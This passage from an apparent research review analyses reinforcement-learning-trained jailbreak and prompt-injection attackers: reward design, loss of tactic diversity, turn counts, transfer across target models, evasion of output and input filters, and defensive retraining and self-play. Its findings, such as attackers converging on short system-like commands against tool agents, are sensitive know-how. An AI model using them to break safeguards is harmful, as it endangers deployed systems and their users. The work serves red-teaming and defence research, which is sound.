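$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

TROJail's training includes an entropy term with a weight of 0.01, and MJ's includes one with a weight of 0.001. Such terms usually apply to the choice of each next token, so they can encourage unusual words without encouraging unusual tactics.

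The penalty for drifting from the reference model also preserves some variety, depending on its weight $\beta$. In the formula for the best policy, given under the first view, a tactic whose success rate is 10 percentage points higher than a rival's has its odds relative to that rival multiplied by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$, but nearly half a billion when $\beta = 0.005$, the weight in both of Tava's experiments. Training stops long before it reaches that optimum, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figure, but a penalty this light can't be expected to protect the weaker tactic. MJ uses no such penalty.

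Collapse also happens outside jailbreaking. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents trained over many turns, describes an "Echo Trap" in which models converge on fixed phrasing. The spread of rewards and the entropy often became unstable before performance fell. In one run, the spread was lowest around step 70, and the average reward peaked at step 120. For an attacker, a shrinking spread is an ambiguous warning, because rewards also become more alike when nearly every attack succeeds.

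Entropy can appear normal even when the model has stopped responding to its input, which *RAGEN-2* (2026) calls template collapse. When the rewards for a prompt barely differ, the learning signal from the task is weak, but the regularising terms, which don't depend on the input, act as strongly as before. Over time they can erase the model's dependence on its input. The paper's remedy is to train on the prompts whose rewards vary most. Simply raising the entropy weight might make a jailbreak attacker's messages more random and even less responsive to the target's replies.

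Other remedies reward novelty directly. For single-message attackers, Hong and colleagues added a novelty objective in their 2024 work on curiosity-driven red teaming, as Tava notes. Beutel and colleagues gave each goal its own criterion for success, so repeating an attack suited to one goal wouldn't satisfy the others.

Xiong and colleagues added to TROJail a diversity reward that combines embedding distance with Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the attacks share. On HarmBench, the reward raised the diversity score by almost a quarter and lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point. On StrongREJECT, success rose from 93.9% to 95.1%. Some of the gain in diversity was to be expected, though, because the reward and the test both use embedding distance.

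*PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers can satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. It instead keeps a dictionary of known strategies and rewards successful attacks that fall outside it. The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one missing strategy and repeat it. It also has to keep old entries, because an attacker compared only with its latest attempts could return to earlier strategies.

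### What MJ's diversity bonus cost

Park and colleagues tested an optional bonus that compares all the messages a group sends at the same turn. They put the inner products of the messages' embeddings in a matrix $L_t$ and give message $i$ the bonus

$$d_{i,t} = \log\frac{\det(L_t + I)}{\det(L_t^{(-i)} + I)},$$

where $L_t^{(-i)}$ is the same matrix without message $i$, and $I$ is an identity matrix of matching size. The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more different directions, so the ratio measures how much variety the message adds. If all embeddings have length 1, each of ten identical messages gets a bonus of $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. Each of ten completely unrelated messages gets $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

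A message receives the bonus for originality only if the target's reply to it scores above a threshold, so the attacker isn't rewarded for failing in varied ways. A harmless opening also gets no direct bonus, however original it is, so the bonus mostly encourages different ways to finish an attack.

With the fixed weighting, the Qwen3-4B attacker had wider coverage and its average ASR@3 fell only slightly, from 97.26% to 95.98% on the training target and from 98.08% to 96.21% on three others. The older Qwen2.5-3B attacker also lost about a percentage point on average, but its success rate against Gemma-2-9B rose from 80.1% to 84.1%. More variety may help when the attacker's most frequent tactic works poorly on a particular target, but the difference could also be chance because it comes from single training runs.

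More successful attackers aren't always less varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, but the more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied. One explanation is that an attacker with little skill succeeds in only a few similar ways.

An attacker can also reach a high success rate over many attempts without varying its tactics. *MT-JailBench* compared two prompted attackers, one that resampled messages from a fixed strategy and one that worked through a list of distinct strategies. The fixed-strategy attacker reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the other eventually matched it. Random variation within one strategy was enough to break a target, but a developer who wants to repair several weaknesses still has to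 know whether the successful attacks exploit different ones.

### Slingshot's short commands

Slingshot, the attacker in *David vs. Goliath*, could hold a conversation but learned to rely on something closer to a command. It has no tools of its own, but it talks to an agent that can use tools for email, banking and similar work. Its goal is to make the agent take an action it would normally refuse. A program determines success by checking whether the agent made the required tool calls, which avoids the risk of a judge model misclassifying a failure as a success.

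The attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 70 tasks against Qwen2.5-32B, with no examples of successful attacks to imitate. Half of its practice was against an ordinary version of the agent and half against one with instructions to be vigilant about security. The reward was

$$R = (R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{shape}})\,P_{\text{quit}}\,P_{\text{refusal}}\,P_{\text{gibberish}}.$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the agent took the forbidden action and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{shape}}$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how coherent the attack was, which gave the attacker something to learn from before it first succeeded. The other factors reduce the reward if the agent ends the conversation, refuses, or receives gibberish.

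On 41 held-out tasks, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the same model with attack instructions but no training. Refusals fell from 66.8% to 10.0%. The baseline is low partly because the test included only tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time. Without the coherence score, Slingshot's success fell to 58.5%, so most of the improvement came from the verified reward.

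*David vs. Goliath* found that separate training runs converged on variants of one tactic, short imperative messages that resemble system instructions, rather than the elaborate social engineering that had been expected. A version of the attacker limited to a single message did almost as well. Without the gibberish penalty, the attacker often filled all the available space, but with repetition rather than more planning.

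The reward may have encouraged this brevity. If the agent refuses at any point and later complies, $P_{\text{refusal}}$ halves the reward. An attack with a coherence score of 0.6 would earn 1.6 for a success without a refusal but 0.8 for a success after one. This gives the attacker little incentive to learn to recover from refusals. Making an agent take one action may also need less preparation than eliciting a long, detailed answer.

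### Early successes

MJ could use up to five turns, but its successes usually came early. Park and colleagues recorded the turn at which each successful attack first drew a harmful reply. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the average across five targets was 1.67 for MJ and 3.06 for SEMA. With Qwen3Guard, which supplied both attackers' rewards in this comparison, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.43 and 1.56.

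Most of MJ's HarmBench successes against Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B came in reply to the first message. On Llama-3.1-8B, MJ's training target, attacks succeeded on turn 1.43 on average. Any success after the first turn came on turn 2 or later, so at most 43% of the successes can have come after the first turn, and at least 57% came on it. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the average was 1.26, the same reasoning gives at least 74%.

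The two rewards explain much of this. MJ's attacker earns five rewards if the target complies at turn one and keeps complying, while SEMA's attacker gains nothing by succeeding sooner. The averages also leave out failed attacks, and the two attackers succeeded on different sets of requests. The averages therefore show that MJ often doesn't need a conversation against these targets, but they don't establish whether SEMA needs one.

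### Why more turns may help

Several results suggest that trained attackers do benefit from the conversation. TROJail's single-attempt success rose as Xiong and colleagues allowed more turns, levelling off after about four on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and more gradually on Llama-3.1-8B. TROJail also stayed ahead of the other methods they tested at larger limits, so its lead doesn't depend on finishing within five turns. When they sorted requests by how many of eight other methods had failed on them, TROJail's successes took more turns on the harder requests. They interpret this as the attacker adapting to stronger resistance.

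An attacker that ignored the conversation and kept trying could produce the same pattern. Suppose each message succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of the earlier messages, and the dialogue stops at the first success. The table shows what happens for an easy request and a hard one.

| | Easy request ($p = 0.6$) | Hard request ($p = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Success within one turn | 60% | 20% |
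| Success within five turns | 99% | 67% |
| Success within eight turns | 99.9% | 83% |
| Average turn of success, five-turn limit | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Success rises with the turn limit and then levels off, and harder requests take longer, without any adaptation at all.

The same problem affects comparisons between one turn and several. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that a prompted attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the improvement to the attacker adapting during the conversation. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time ($1 - 0.65^5$). Real retries would do worse because some requests are harder than others. Slingshot, for example, went from 67.0% with one attempt to only 80.4% with ten. Conversation may well have helped AutoAdv, but these two success rates can't show that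 it did.

*MT-JailBench* shows how much retries can matter. When it limited attackers to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts, X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 points, depending on the target, while Crescendo's changed by at most 5. Both attackers write each message after reading the conversation so far, and both did better in the controlled comparison than most attackers that plan ahead. This is some evidence that reading the replies helps, although the attackers differ in other ways and none was trained with reinforcement learning.

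Even when a conversation's content helps, the exchange of messages may not be necessary. *M2S* (2025) merged the attacker's side of multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and found that these often worked as well as the originals or better. Song and colleagues, however, found that multi-turn dialogues succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts for the same harmful requests. A separate attack method had written their single prompts, so the two conditions differed in more than the number of turns, and *M2S* is the closer test of whether the target has to reply along the way.

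### Telling context from repeated attempts

Conversation can matter in two ways. Earlier turns may make the target more willing to comply, and the target's replies may help the attacker choose its next message. Three tests would separate these effects from simple retries:

1. **Fresh starts.** Compare one five-turn dialogue with five opening messages in separate conversations. Both get five replies from the target, so any advantage for the dialogue must come from more than the number of tries. The researchers should train an attacker for each format, since a message that works well as a third turn may be a poor opening.
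2. **The last message alone.** Take the message that succeeded and send it in a new conversation. If it works just as often there, the target didn't need the earlier turns.
3. **Swapped replies.** Let the target see the real conversation, but show the attacker replies from another dialogue on the same request. If success doesn't fall, the attacker isn't making use of what the target tells it.

Existing turn-limit results could also be more informative if researchers calculated the chance of success at each turn among dialogues that hadn't yet succeeded. With $S_t$ as the share of dialogues that have succeeded by turn $t$, that chance is

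$$h_t = \frac{S_t - S_{t-1}}{1 - S_{t-1}}.$$

If 30% of dialogues succeed by turn one, 51% by turn two and 66% by turn three, $h_t$ is about 30% throughout, which is what retries would give. A value that rises from turn to turn would suggest that earlier turns help later ones succeed. A falling value is harder to interpret, because easy requests succeed first and the hard ones remain.

The best evidence so far that the target's behavior depends on earlier turns is the deletion test that He and colleagues ran. Retries alone wouldn't explain why removing an earlier turn so often made a successful attack fail. There is less evidence that attackers use the target's replies. SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA on heavily safeguarded models may be a sign that they do, but access to the replies wasn't the only difference between the two. Swapping the replies would be most useful on such models, where an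 attacker usually can't succeed with its first message.

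## Whether an attacker trained on one model works on others

Training an attacker takes thousands of dialogues with its target. Researchers can run these against an open model on their own machines, but a commercial provider may limit their requests or block their account. If the attacker transfers, researchers can train it on the open model and use the commercial one only for testing.

An attacker may succeed often on unseen targets because it has learned to exploit weaknesses that many models share, or because those targets are so easy to break that most attackers would succeed. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing it with other attackers' success rates on the same targets helps, and the most useful comparison is with the same attacker before reinforcement learning.

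### Practising on a very small model

DialTree provides the best evidence that models share weaknesses. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues trained its attacker only against Llama-3.2-1B, yet its success rate averaged 81.5% over 12 other models with one attempt per request. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only the highest harm score counted as a success. The first version of the paper reported 85.3% over ten models. The average fell because the paper later added the two hardest targets, Claude Sonnet 4 (71%) and gpt-oss-20b (53.5%).

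Some of the other targets were also easy for rival attackers. Jailbreak-R1, which attacks with a single message, scored 76% on Grok 4, one point more than DialTree. But on Claude Sonnet 4, no rival exceeded 26% and most stayed below 10%, so an easy target can't explain DialTree's 71% there.

It is less clear how much of this skill came from practice against the small model. In the ablations described earlier, the attacker scored 53.2% on three unseen models with only fine-tuning on example conversations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 76.2%. Practice against a one-billion-parameter model therefore taught the attacker something that worked on larger models, but it could already attack them fairly well after fine-tuning alone.

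### When the test models are too similar

MJ's results show that a narrow set of test models can be misleading. Park and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama-3.1-8B and allowed three attempts per request. The table compares the adaptive version of MJ with X-Teaming, a prompted attacker, with results averaged over three collections of requests.

| Unseen target | MJ, trained on Llama-3.1-8B | X-Teaming |
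|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.1% | 53.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | Not reported |

On the first three models, MJ scored between 94% and 100% on every collection. But X-Teaming jailbroke Mistral and Qwen on more than 80% of requests without training, so MJ's high scores on those two models are weak evidence of what it had learned. Gemma is a better test, and MJ's 42-point lead there suggests that some of its skill transferred.

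On gpt-oss-20b, MJ scored only 11% to 20%, depending on the collection. With one attempt and only the last reply counted, it scored 1% to 4%. If Park and colleagues had tested only the three similar models, the attacker would have seemed to work on almost any model.

Other attackers did much better than MJ on gpt-oss-20b. In tests by He and colleagues, an untrained Qwen2.5-3B attacker reached a 42% success rate with three attempts, and a TRACE attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B reached 51% with one. DialTree's 53.5% also came from a single attempt. An attacker trained on a weaker model can therefore still jailbreak gpt-oss-20b about half the time, so MJ's failure may have more to do with MJ or the test conditions than with transfer in general.

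MJ's attacker tends to succeed on the first message, which may be part of the explanation, because attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely recovered from an early refusal. The test conditions may also have differed, since He and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, which could make it easier to break. Testing MJ's attacker before training, under the same conditions as the trained one, would show whether training against Llama helped or hurt it on gpt-oss-20b.

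### The case for tougher training targets

One proposed remedy is to train against a model that is harder to break. Suppose ten tactics work on an easy model, but only three of them work on a hard one. An attacker trained on the hard model has to learn at least one of those three, which will also work on the easy model. If an attacker trained on the easy model settles on one of the ten at random, its tactic has a 70% chance of failing on the hard model.

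This argument assumes that attacks that work on the tougher model also work on the easier one. If each model has its own weaknesses, training against the tougher one may not help against the easier one.

MJ's results fit the assumption well. When Park and colleagues trained the attacker against gpt-oss-20b instead, the best version averaged 95.8% on that model and 98.7% on the four smaller ones, again with three attempts. Training against the harder target barely reduced its success on the easier ones. With the fixed weighting, the attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b also reached 98.5% on GPT-4.1-mini and 98.3% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged over three judges and three collections.

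GPT-4.1-mini is a weak test of whether training against a tougher target helps, because attackers trained against Llama models already do well on it. DialTree scored 90% with a single attempt after training against Llama-3.2-1B, and SEMA scored about 80% after training against Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a newer model, but the result there can't be credited to the tougher training target without knowing how the attacker trained on Llama does on the same model.

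### TROJail's transfer results

Xiong and colleagues trained a separate TROJail attacker against each of four models and tested every attacker on all four. They conclude that more robust targets force the attacker to develop strategies that generalise better. The table shows success with three attempts, averaged over three collections. Italics mark results on the model the attacker was trained against.

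| Trained against | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.3% | *77.8%* | 92.1% | 95.2% | 84.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *80.6%* | 71.2% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 82.22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 67.6% | *92.3%* | 92.8% | 72.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 40.2% | 85.3% | *94.3%* | 55.86% |

The last column supports them less than it seems to, because each average covers a different set of models. The two tougher targets, Gemma and Llama, did produce the attackers with the highest averages, but the average for the attacker trained on Llama leaves out Llama itself, which is included in the average for the attacker trained on Qwen.

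A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose attacker $i$'s success on model $j$ is its own skill $a_i$ plus the ease of the model, $e_j$. With $n$ models, its average on unseen targets is

$$U_i = a_i + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j.$$

An attacker's average on unseen models leaves out the model it was trained on. With four models and two equally skilled attackers, if one attacker's training target is 30 points easier than the other's, its average on unseen models will be 10 points lower. Tougher targets would therefore appear to produce better attackers even if the choice of training target made no difference.

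It is fairer to compare two attackers only on models that neither was trained on. For the Llama-trained and Qwen-trained attackers, those models are Gemma and Mistral. The Llama-trained attacker does better on Gemma and the Qwen-trained one does better on Mistral, but they average 79.6% and 80.2% respectively across the two models, so the Llama-trained attacker's apparent 9-point lead disappears. By the same method, the Gemma-trained attacker's lead over the Qwen-trained one falls from about 12 points to 5.

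Only the Mistral-trained attacker remains far behind the others. Mistral was the easiest target to break, which fits the claim that harder targets produce more general attackers, but Qwen was nearly as easy and produced a reasonably general attacker. Four training targets, apparently with one run each, are too few to establish a rule. SEMA's ablations also give the claim some support, because replacing its training target with a better-defended model raised average success on three test models by 12 to 19 points.

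### What TRACE adds

He and colleagues ran a similar comparison with TRACE, using a single attempt per request, and also report results for the untrained attacker. The figures below are averages over three collections, and italics again mark training targets.

| Trained against | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target (untrained) | 43.0% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *90.9%* | 41.3% | 42.9% |
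| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | *78.4%* | 51.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5% | 57.4% | *80.1%* |
| Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 89.6% | *87.4%* | *84.3%* |

Comparing the trained attackers with the untrained row shows how much of the learned skill transfers. Training against Llama raises success on Llama by 55 points, while training against Qwen raises it by 18 and training against gpt-oss-20b by 34. On gpt-oss-20b, direct training raises success by 59 points, and training against the other two models raises it by 22 and 30. So for Llama and gpt-oss-20b, training against a different model gives about a third to three-fifths of the improvement from direct training. The rest seems to be specific to the training target.

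Attackers trained on tougher targets do better on unseen models, but by less than their average success rates suggest. Those averages are 72.0% for the attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b, 69.1% for the one trained on Llama and 42.1% for the one trained on Qwen. When attackers are compared on the same unseen model, the gpt-oss-20b-trained attacker beats the Qwen-trained one by 16 points on Llama, and the Llama-trained attacker beats it by 8 points on gpt-oss-20b.

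The results also show that models can be hard to break in different ways. Llama and gpt-oss-20b are both hard to break, yet an attacker trained on either one falls more than 20 points short of the specialist on the other. Successful attacks on the two models also tend to begin differently. A guard model labelled 31% of first messages unsafe in successful attacks on Llama, but only 2% in successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b. An attacker that has learned to open cautiously against gpt-oss-20b may therefore miss more direct openings that would work on Llama.

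### Comparing the attempt counts

On HarmBench alone, the TRACE attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B with one attempt. MJ's gpt-oss-trained attacker had three attempts, which may explain its higher success rate on Llama. That rate must have been at least about 95%, because the attacker averaged 98.7% over four models.

If TRACE's attempts were independent and every request equally hard, three attempts would give a success rate of $1 - 0.44^3$, or about 91%. Retries usually help less than that. In the same paper, a TROJail attacker's success rate on Llama rose from 56.4% with one attempt to 81.8% with three. A similar improvement would bring TRACE to about 80%, so the difference in attempt counts would explain more than half of the gap. MJ's newer attacker model could explain some of the rest.

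For attackers trained on Llama and tested on gpt-oss-20b, TRACE's 51% success rate came from one attempt, while MJ's 14% came from three. Accounting for the number of attempts therefore widens the disagreement.

### How the reward affects transfer

The choice of training target may matter less for transfer than the reward. He et al. trained attackers with and without TRACE's refusal penalty, which discourages messages that the training target refuses. The penalty made the attacker better against that target but much worse against other models.

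| Trained against | Tested on | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same model | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Same model | 83.9% | 76.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2% | 70.2% |

The penalty raises the attacker's score by 4 to 7 points on the model it was trained against and lowers it by 21 to 39 points on the others. With the penalty, the attacker sends more openly unsafe messages in the middle turns. He et al. interpret this as the attacker learning exactly where one model's refusals begin. Without the penalty, it learns a slower, more cautious approach that also works on other models.

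However, an attacker trained on an easy target can outperform one trained on a tougher target if its reward is more suitable. An attacker trained without the penalty on Qwen, the easiest of TRACE's three main targets, scored 66.2% on gpt-oss-20b. The attacker trained on the tougher Llama, apparently with the penalty, scored about 50% there.

MJ's different weightings show a similar pattern. The two that did best on the training target, adaptive weighting and fixed weighting with full credit for later replies, scored only 14.2% and 21.5% on gpt-oss-20b. The versions with half that credit or none did worse on the training target, but both scored about 29% on gpt-oss-20b. Each result probably comes from a single training run, but the results fit the idea that an attacker can gain its last few points on one model by becoming less effective against others.

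### Two training targets and model families

TRACE performed best overall when trained against Llama and gpt-oss-20b together. This version scored 89.6% on Qwen, which it had not been trained against, about 3 points more than versions trained against only Llama or only gpt-oss-20b. It also beat each of those versions on the model they were trained against, by 9 points on Llama and 4 on gpt-oss-20b.

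He and colleagues left the refusal penalty out of the mixed training, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using two targets. The penalty hurts transfer so much that removing it could account for the whole 3-point gain on Qwen. There was also little room for improvement on Qwen. The mixed attacker's advantage over the single-target attackers also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, the single-target attackers averaged 80.7% on their own targets, compared with 77.7% for the mixed attacker on the same models.

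The results on Google's Gemini models are more persuasive. The mixed attacker scored 79.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with one attempt. The attacker trained on Gemma-3-27B, Google's open model, scored 68.8% and 70.2%. Neither attacker had a refusal penalty. Training on two targets from other companies worked better on Gemini than training on one from Google, though the attackers differed in both the number and the choice of targets.

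He et al. suggest that attacks transfer better within a model family because related models share safety patterns. Their attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7% on the 14-billion-parameter version, 67.3% on the 32-billion and 64.2% on the 72-billion. On HarmBench requests to Llama and gpt-oss-20b, it scored 45% and 43%. But every trained attacker in the comparison jailbroke Qwen2.5-7B easily, and the larger Qwen models may also be easy to jailbreak. Showing a family effect would require testing attackers trained on Llama or gpt-oss-20b against the larger Qwen models and finding that these attackers do worse.

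A better test of mixed training would vary the number of training targets while holding the reward and the total number of dialogues fixed. The test models should include at least one that single-target attackers usually fail to jailbreak.

### How old the test models are

The four small models in most of these comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, all date from 2024. The next table lists larger or harder unseen targets with their release dates. The judges and collections differ across rows, so the rows only roughly indicate relative difficulty.

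| Unseen target | Released | Attacker | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | DialTree | 86.0% | 1 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | DialTree | 86.5% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | DialTree | 87.5% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | DialTree | 90.0% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | DialTree | 71.0% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | TRACE, two targets | 77.8% | 1 |
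| Grok 4 | July 2025 | DialTree | 75.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | DialTree | 53.5% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | TRACE, trained on gpt-oss-20b | 75.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | MJ, trained on gpt-oss-20b | 98.3% | 3 |

All but one of these models are more than a year old, so most of the success rates are for earlier generations of safety training. The models from mid-2025 were somewhat harder to break than those from 2024 and early 2025, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest, was broken on nearly every request.

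SEMA-Auto's results on more recent models, such as GPT-6-Astra, don't measure transfer, because each attacker had trained against the model it was tested on. TRACE's results suggest that an attacker trained only on older open models would succeed much less often against these models. Testing SEMA-Auto's four attackers on each other's targets would give a more current estimate of transfer.

### Transfer to systems with filters

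A deployed product may also have filters, which are separate classifiers that check the user's messages, the model's replies or both. An attacker that succeeds against a model on its own may fail against such a system, because its training didn't reward avoiding the filters.

MJ's reward is highest when Qwen3Guard classifies the reply as unsafe. A provider could also use Qwen3Guard as an output filter. If the provider blocked every reply it flagged, the attacker would have learned to elicit replies that users never see.

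MJ's results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest how effective a Qwen3Guard filter could be. The HarmBench classifier found successful attacks on all 55 JailbreakBench requests, and Qwen3Guard found them on 52. If the HarmBench classifier was right, Qwen3Guard missed the harmful replies to at least three requests. For most of the others, at least one reply would have set off the filter, although another harmful reply might still have passed.

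An input filter would also stop many attacks before the target replies. In the successful dialogues that He and colleagues analysed, Qwen3Guard labelled the attacker's fifth message unsafe in most dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and almost half of those with gpt-oss-20b. The cautious style needed against gpt-oss-20b may therefore transfer better to filtered systems than the more direct style that works on Qwen2.5-7B.

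Real filters may be less strict than this, because providers also have to avoid blocking harmless conversations. An attacker could also be trained against the filtered system and rewarded only for harmful replies that get through. It would succeed less often at first, which would make the sparse reward problem worse, but any tactics it learned would work with the filters in place. Researchers could measure both effects by testing an existing attacker on the same model with and without filters, then training it further with the filters on.

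## Whether trained attackers help to make models safer

A developer can use a successful attack as a training example, and researchers usually justify training attackers by saying that stronger attacks lead to stronger defences. But a model that resists the attacks it was trained on may still fail against new ones, or may resist attacks only by also refusing harmless questions.

### Training a model on the attacks that beat it

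He and colleagues tested the idea by using TRACE's attacks to retrain one of its targets, Qwen2.5-7B.

1. The trained attacker worked through 5,000 harmful requests, which produced 4,464 successful dialogues.
2. The deletion test identified the earlier turns that each success had depended on.
3. A guard model separated turns with harmless replies, called latent-risk turns, from turns with harmful replies. The last turn of each dialogue always counted as harmful.
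4. A rewriting step produced a better reply for each turn. For latent-risk turns, the new reply still answered the question but left out details that would help with later misuse. For harmful turns, it refused and explained the risk.
5. DPO trained the target to prefer the new replies to the originals, using about 7,000 pairs. Latent-risk turns supplied about a third of them.

The next table compares the result with two earlier defences. SafeMT fine-tunes a model on dialogues from ActorAttack, and MUSE-D uses preference pairs from another prompted attacker, MUSE-A. Each figure is the success rate of an attack on the defended model.

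| Defence | TRACE | ActorAttack | MUSE-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| SafeMT | 28.3% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| MUSE-D | 50.9% | 30.8% | 6.3% |
| TRACE, harmful turns only | 10.1% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| TRACE, all turns | 9.4% | 15.7% | 1.9% |

TRACE's success rate fell from 87.84% to 9.43% against the defended model. The model also resisted two attacks that had supplied none of its training data. The older defences gave much less protection against TRACE. This is good evidence that a strong attacker can produce useful training data.

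However, TRACE's way of dividing credit contributed little to the defence. Adding the latent-risk turns lowered TRACE's success rate from 10.1% to 9.4%, a difference of one request out of 159. Nearly all the protection came from training on the harmful replies, which any successful attacker could supply.

The defended model's general ability changed little. Accuracy went from 73.3% to 73.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 86.5% to 84.5% on school maths problems, and from 34.2% to 35.6% on graduate-level science questions. But none of these tests contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure whether it refuses too much.

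### What a retrained attacker would do

The 9.43% is for an attacker trained to beat the original model. He and colleagues don't report results for an attacker retrained against the defended model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues for testing a defence against the strongest possible attacker, one that adapts to the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power.

Retraining the attacker looks feasible. TRACE trains on groups of eight dialogues. If every request were equally hard, a 9.43% success rate would put at least one success in about 55% of groups, which would give the attacker something to learn from. Training would also take only about four hours.

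Results on prompt injection suggest that the attacker would recover at least some of its success. *CoDeL* (2026) trains an attacker and a defended agent together, then freezes each side in turn. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero. The attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% when the defender was frozen. A steep fall against fixed attacks is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence of what an adaptive attacker could do.

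How much of its success rate an attacker recovers depends on the defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) used GRPO to train a separate attacker against each defended model. It compared two defences that teach a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version, one by training the model's output to match and the other by training its internal activations to match.

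On one prompt-injection benchmark with gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output method and 29.6% against the activation method. In a different prompt-injection test, which used trained attackers, the activation method did better, with attacks succeeding 37.0% of the time compared with 57.4% for the output method. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B from trained prompt-injection attackers. For jailbreaks, the activation method kept trained attackers' success rate near zero on three of five models, whereas they succeeded almost every time against the undefended versions.

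Retraining doesn't always defeat a defence. TRACE's defence trains the model's output, the approach that held up less well for Shah and colleagues, but their training data and attacks differed too much from TRACE's to predict a figure for its defence.

Fixed tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, two simple defences for Llama-3.1-8B allowed 8.0% and 7.0% of fixed attacks to succeed. Against an adaptive attacker, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%, so the defence that had looked slightly better failed almost twice as often as the other.

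### Training both sides together

Co-training replaces the fixed attacker with one that keeps learning as the defender improves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces a method called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. It treats training as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right].$$

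Here the attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y_D$, and $r$ is a judge's score, which is negative for unsafe replies.

Suppose that refusing always scores 0. Then, in theory, no prompt gives the defender a negative expected score at a Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender's overall expected score must be at least 0, because otherwise it would do better to refuse everything. If any prompt led to a negative expected score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

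In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that this guarantees safety only in expectation, so an occasional harmful reply is still possible. They require the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, which rules out unsafe replies altogether. But training only approximates either equilibrium, and both guarantees define safety by the judge's score, so neither covers the judge's mistakes.

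The rewards also have to stop the defender from refusing everything. Both methods start from an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites. The defender earns points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's rewards are the reverse of the defender's, so it can also win by making a harmless request look so harmful that the defender refuses it.

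MAGIC uses two separate models and updates them alternately. Wen and colleagues argue that opposing goals interfere with each other when they share one set of weights. Self-RedTeam's attacker refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks when the shared model was Llama-3.1-8B, which fits that concern, but the Qwen models almost never refused.

### Whether a better attacker makes a better defender

Both methods made Qwen2.5-7B safer on standard tests. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, Self-RedTeam lowered attack success from 86.4% to 48.9%. MAGIC lowered it from 70.1% to 19.8% in its own tests, which used a different judge, Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard had also supplied MAGIC's reward, but attack success also fell when GPT-4o judged a separate set of attacks. For example, the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, a prompted attacker, fell from 75.0% to 54.7%.

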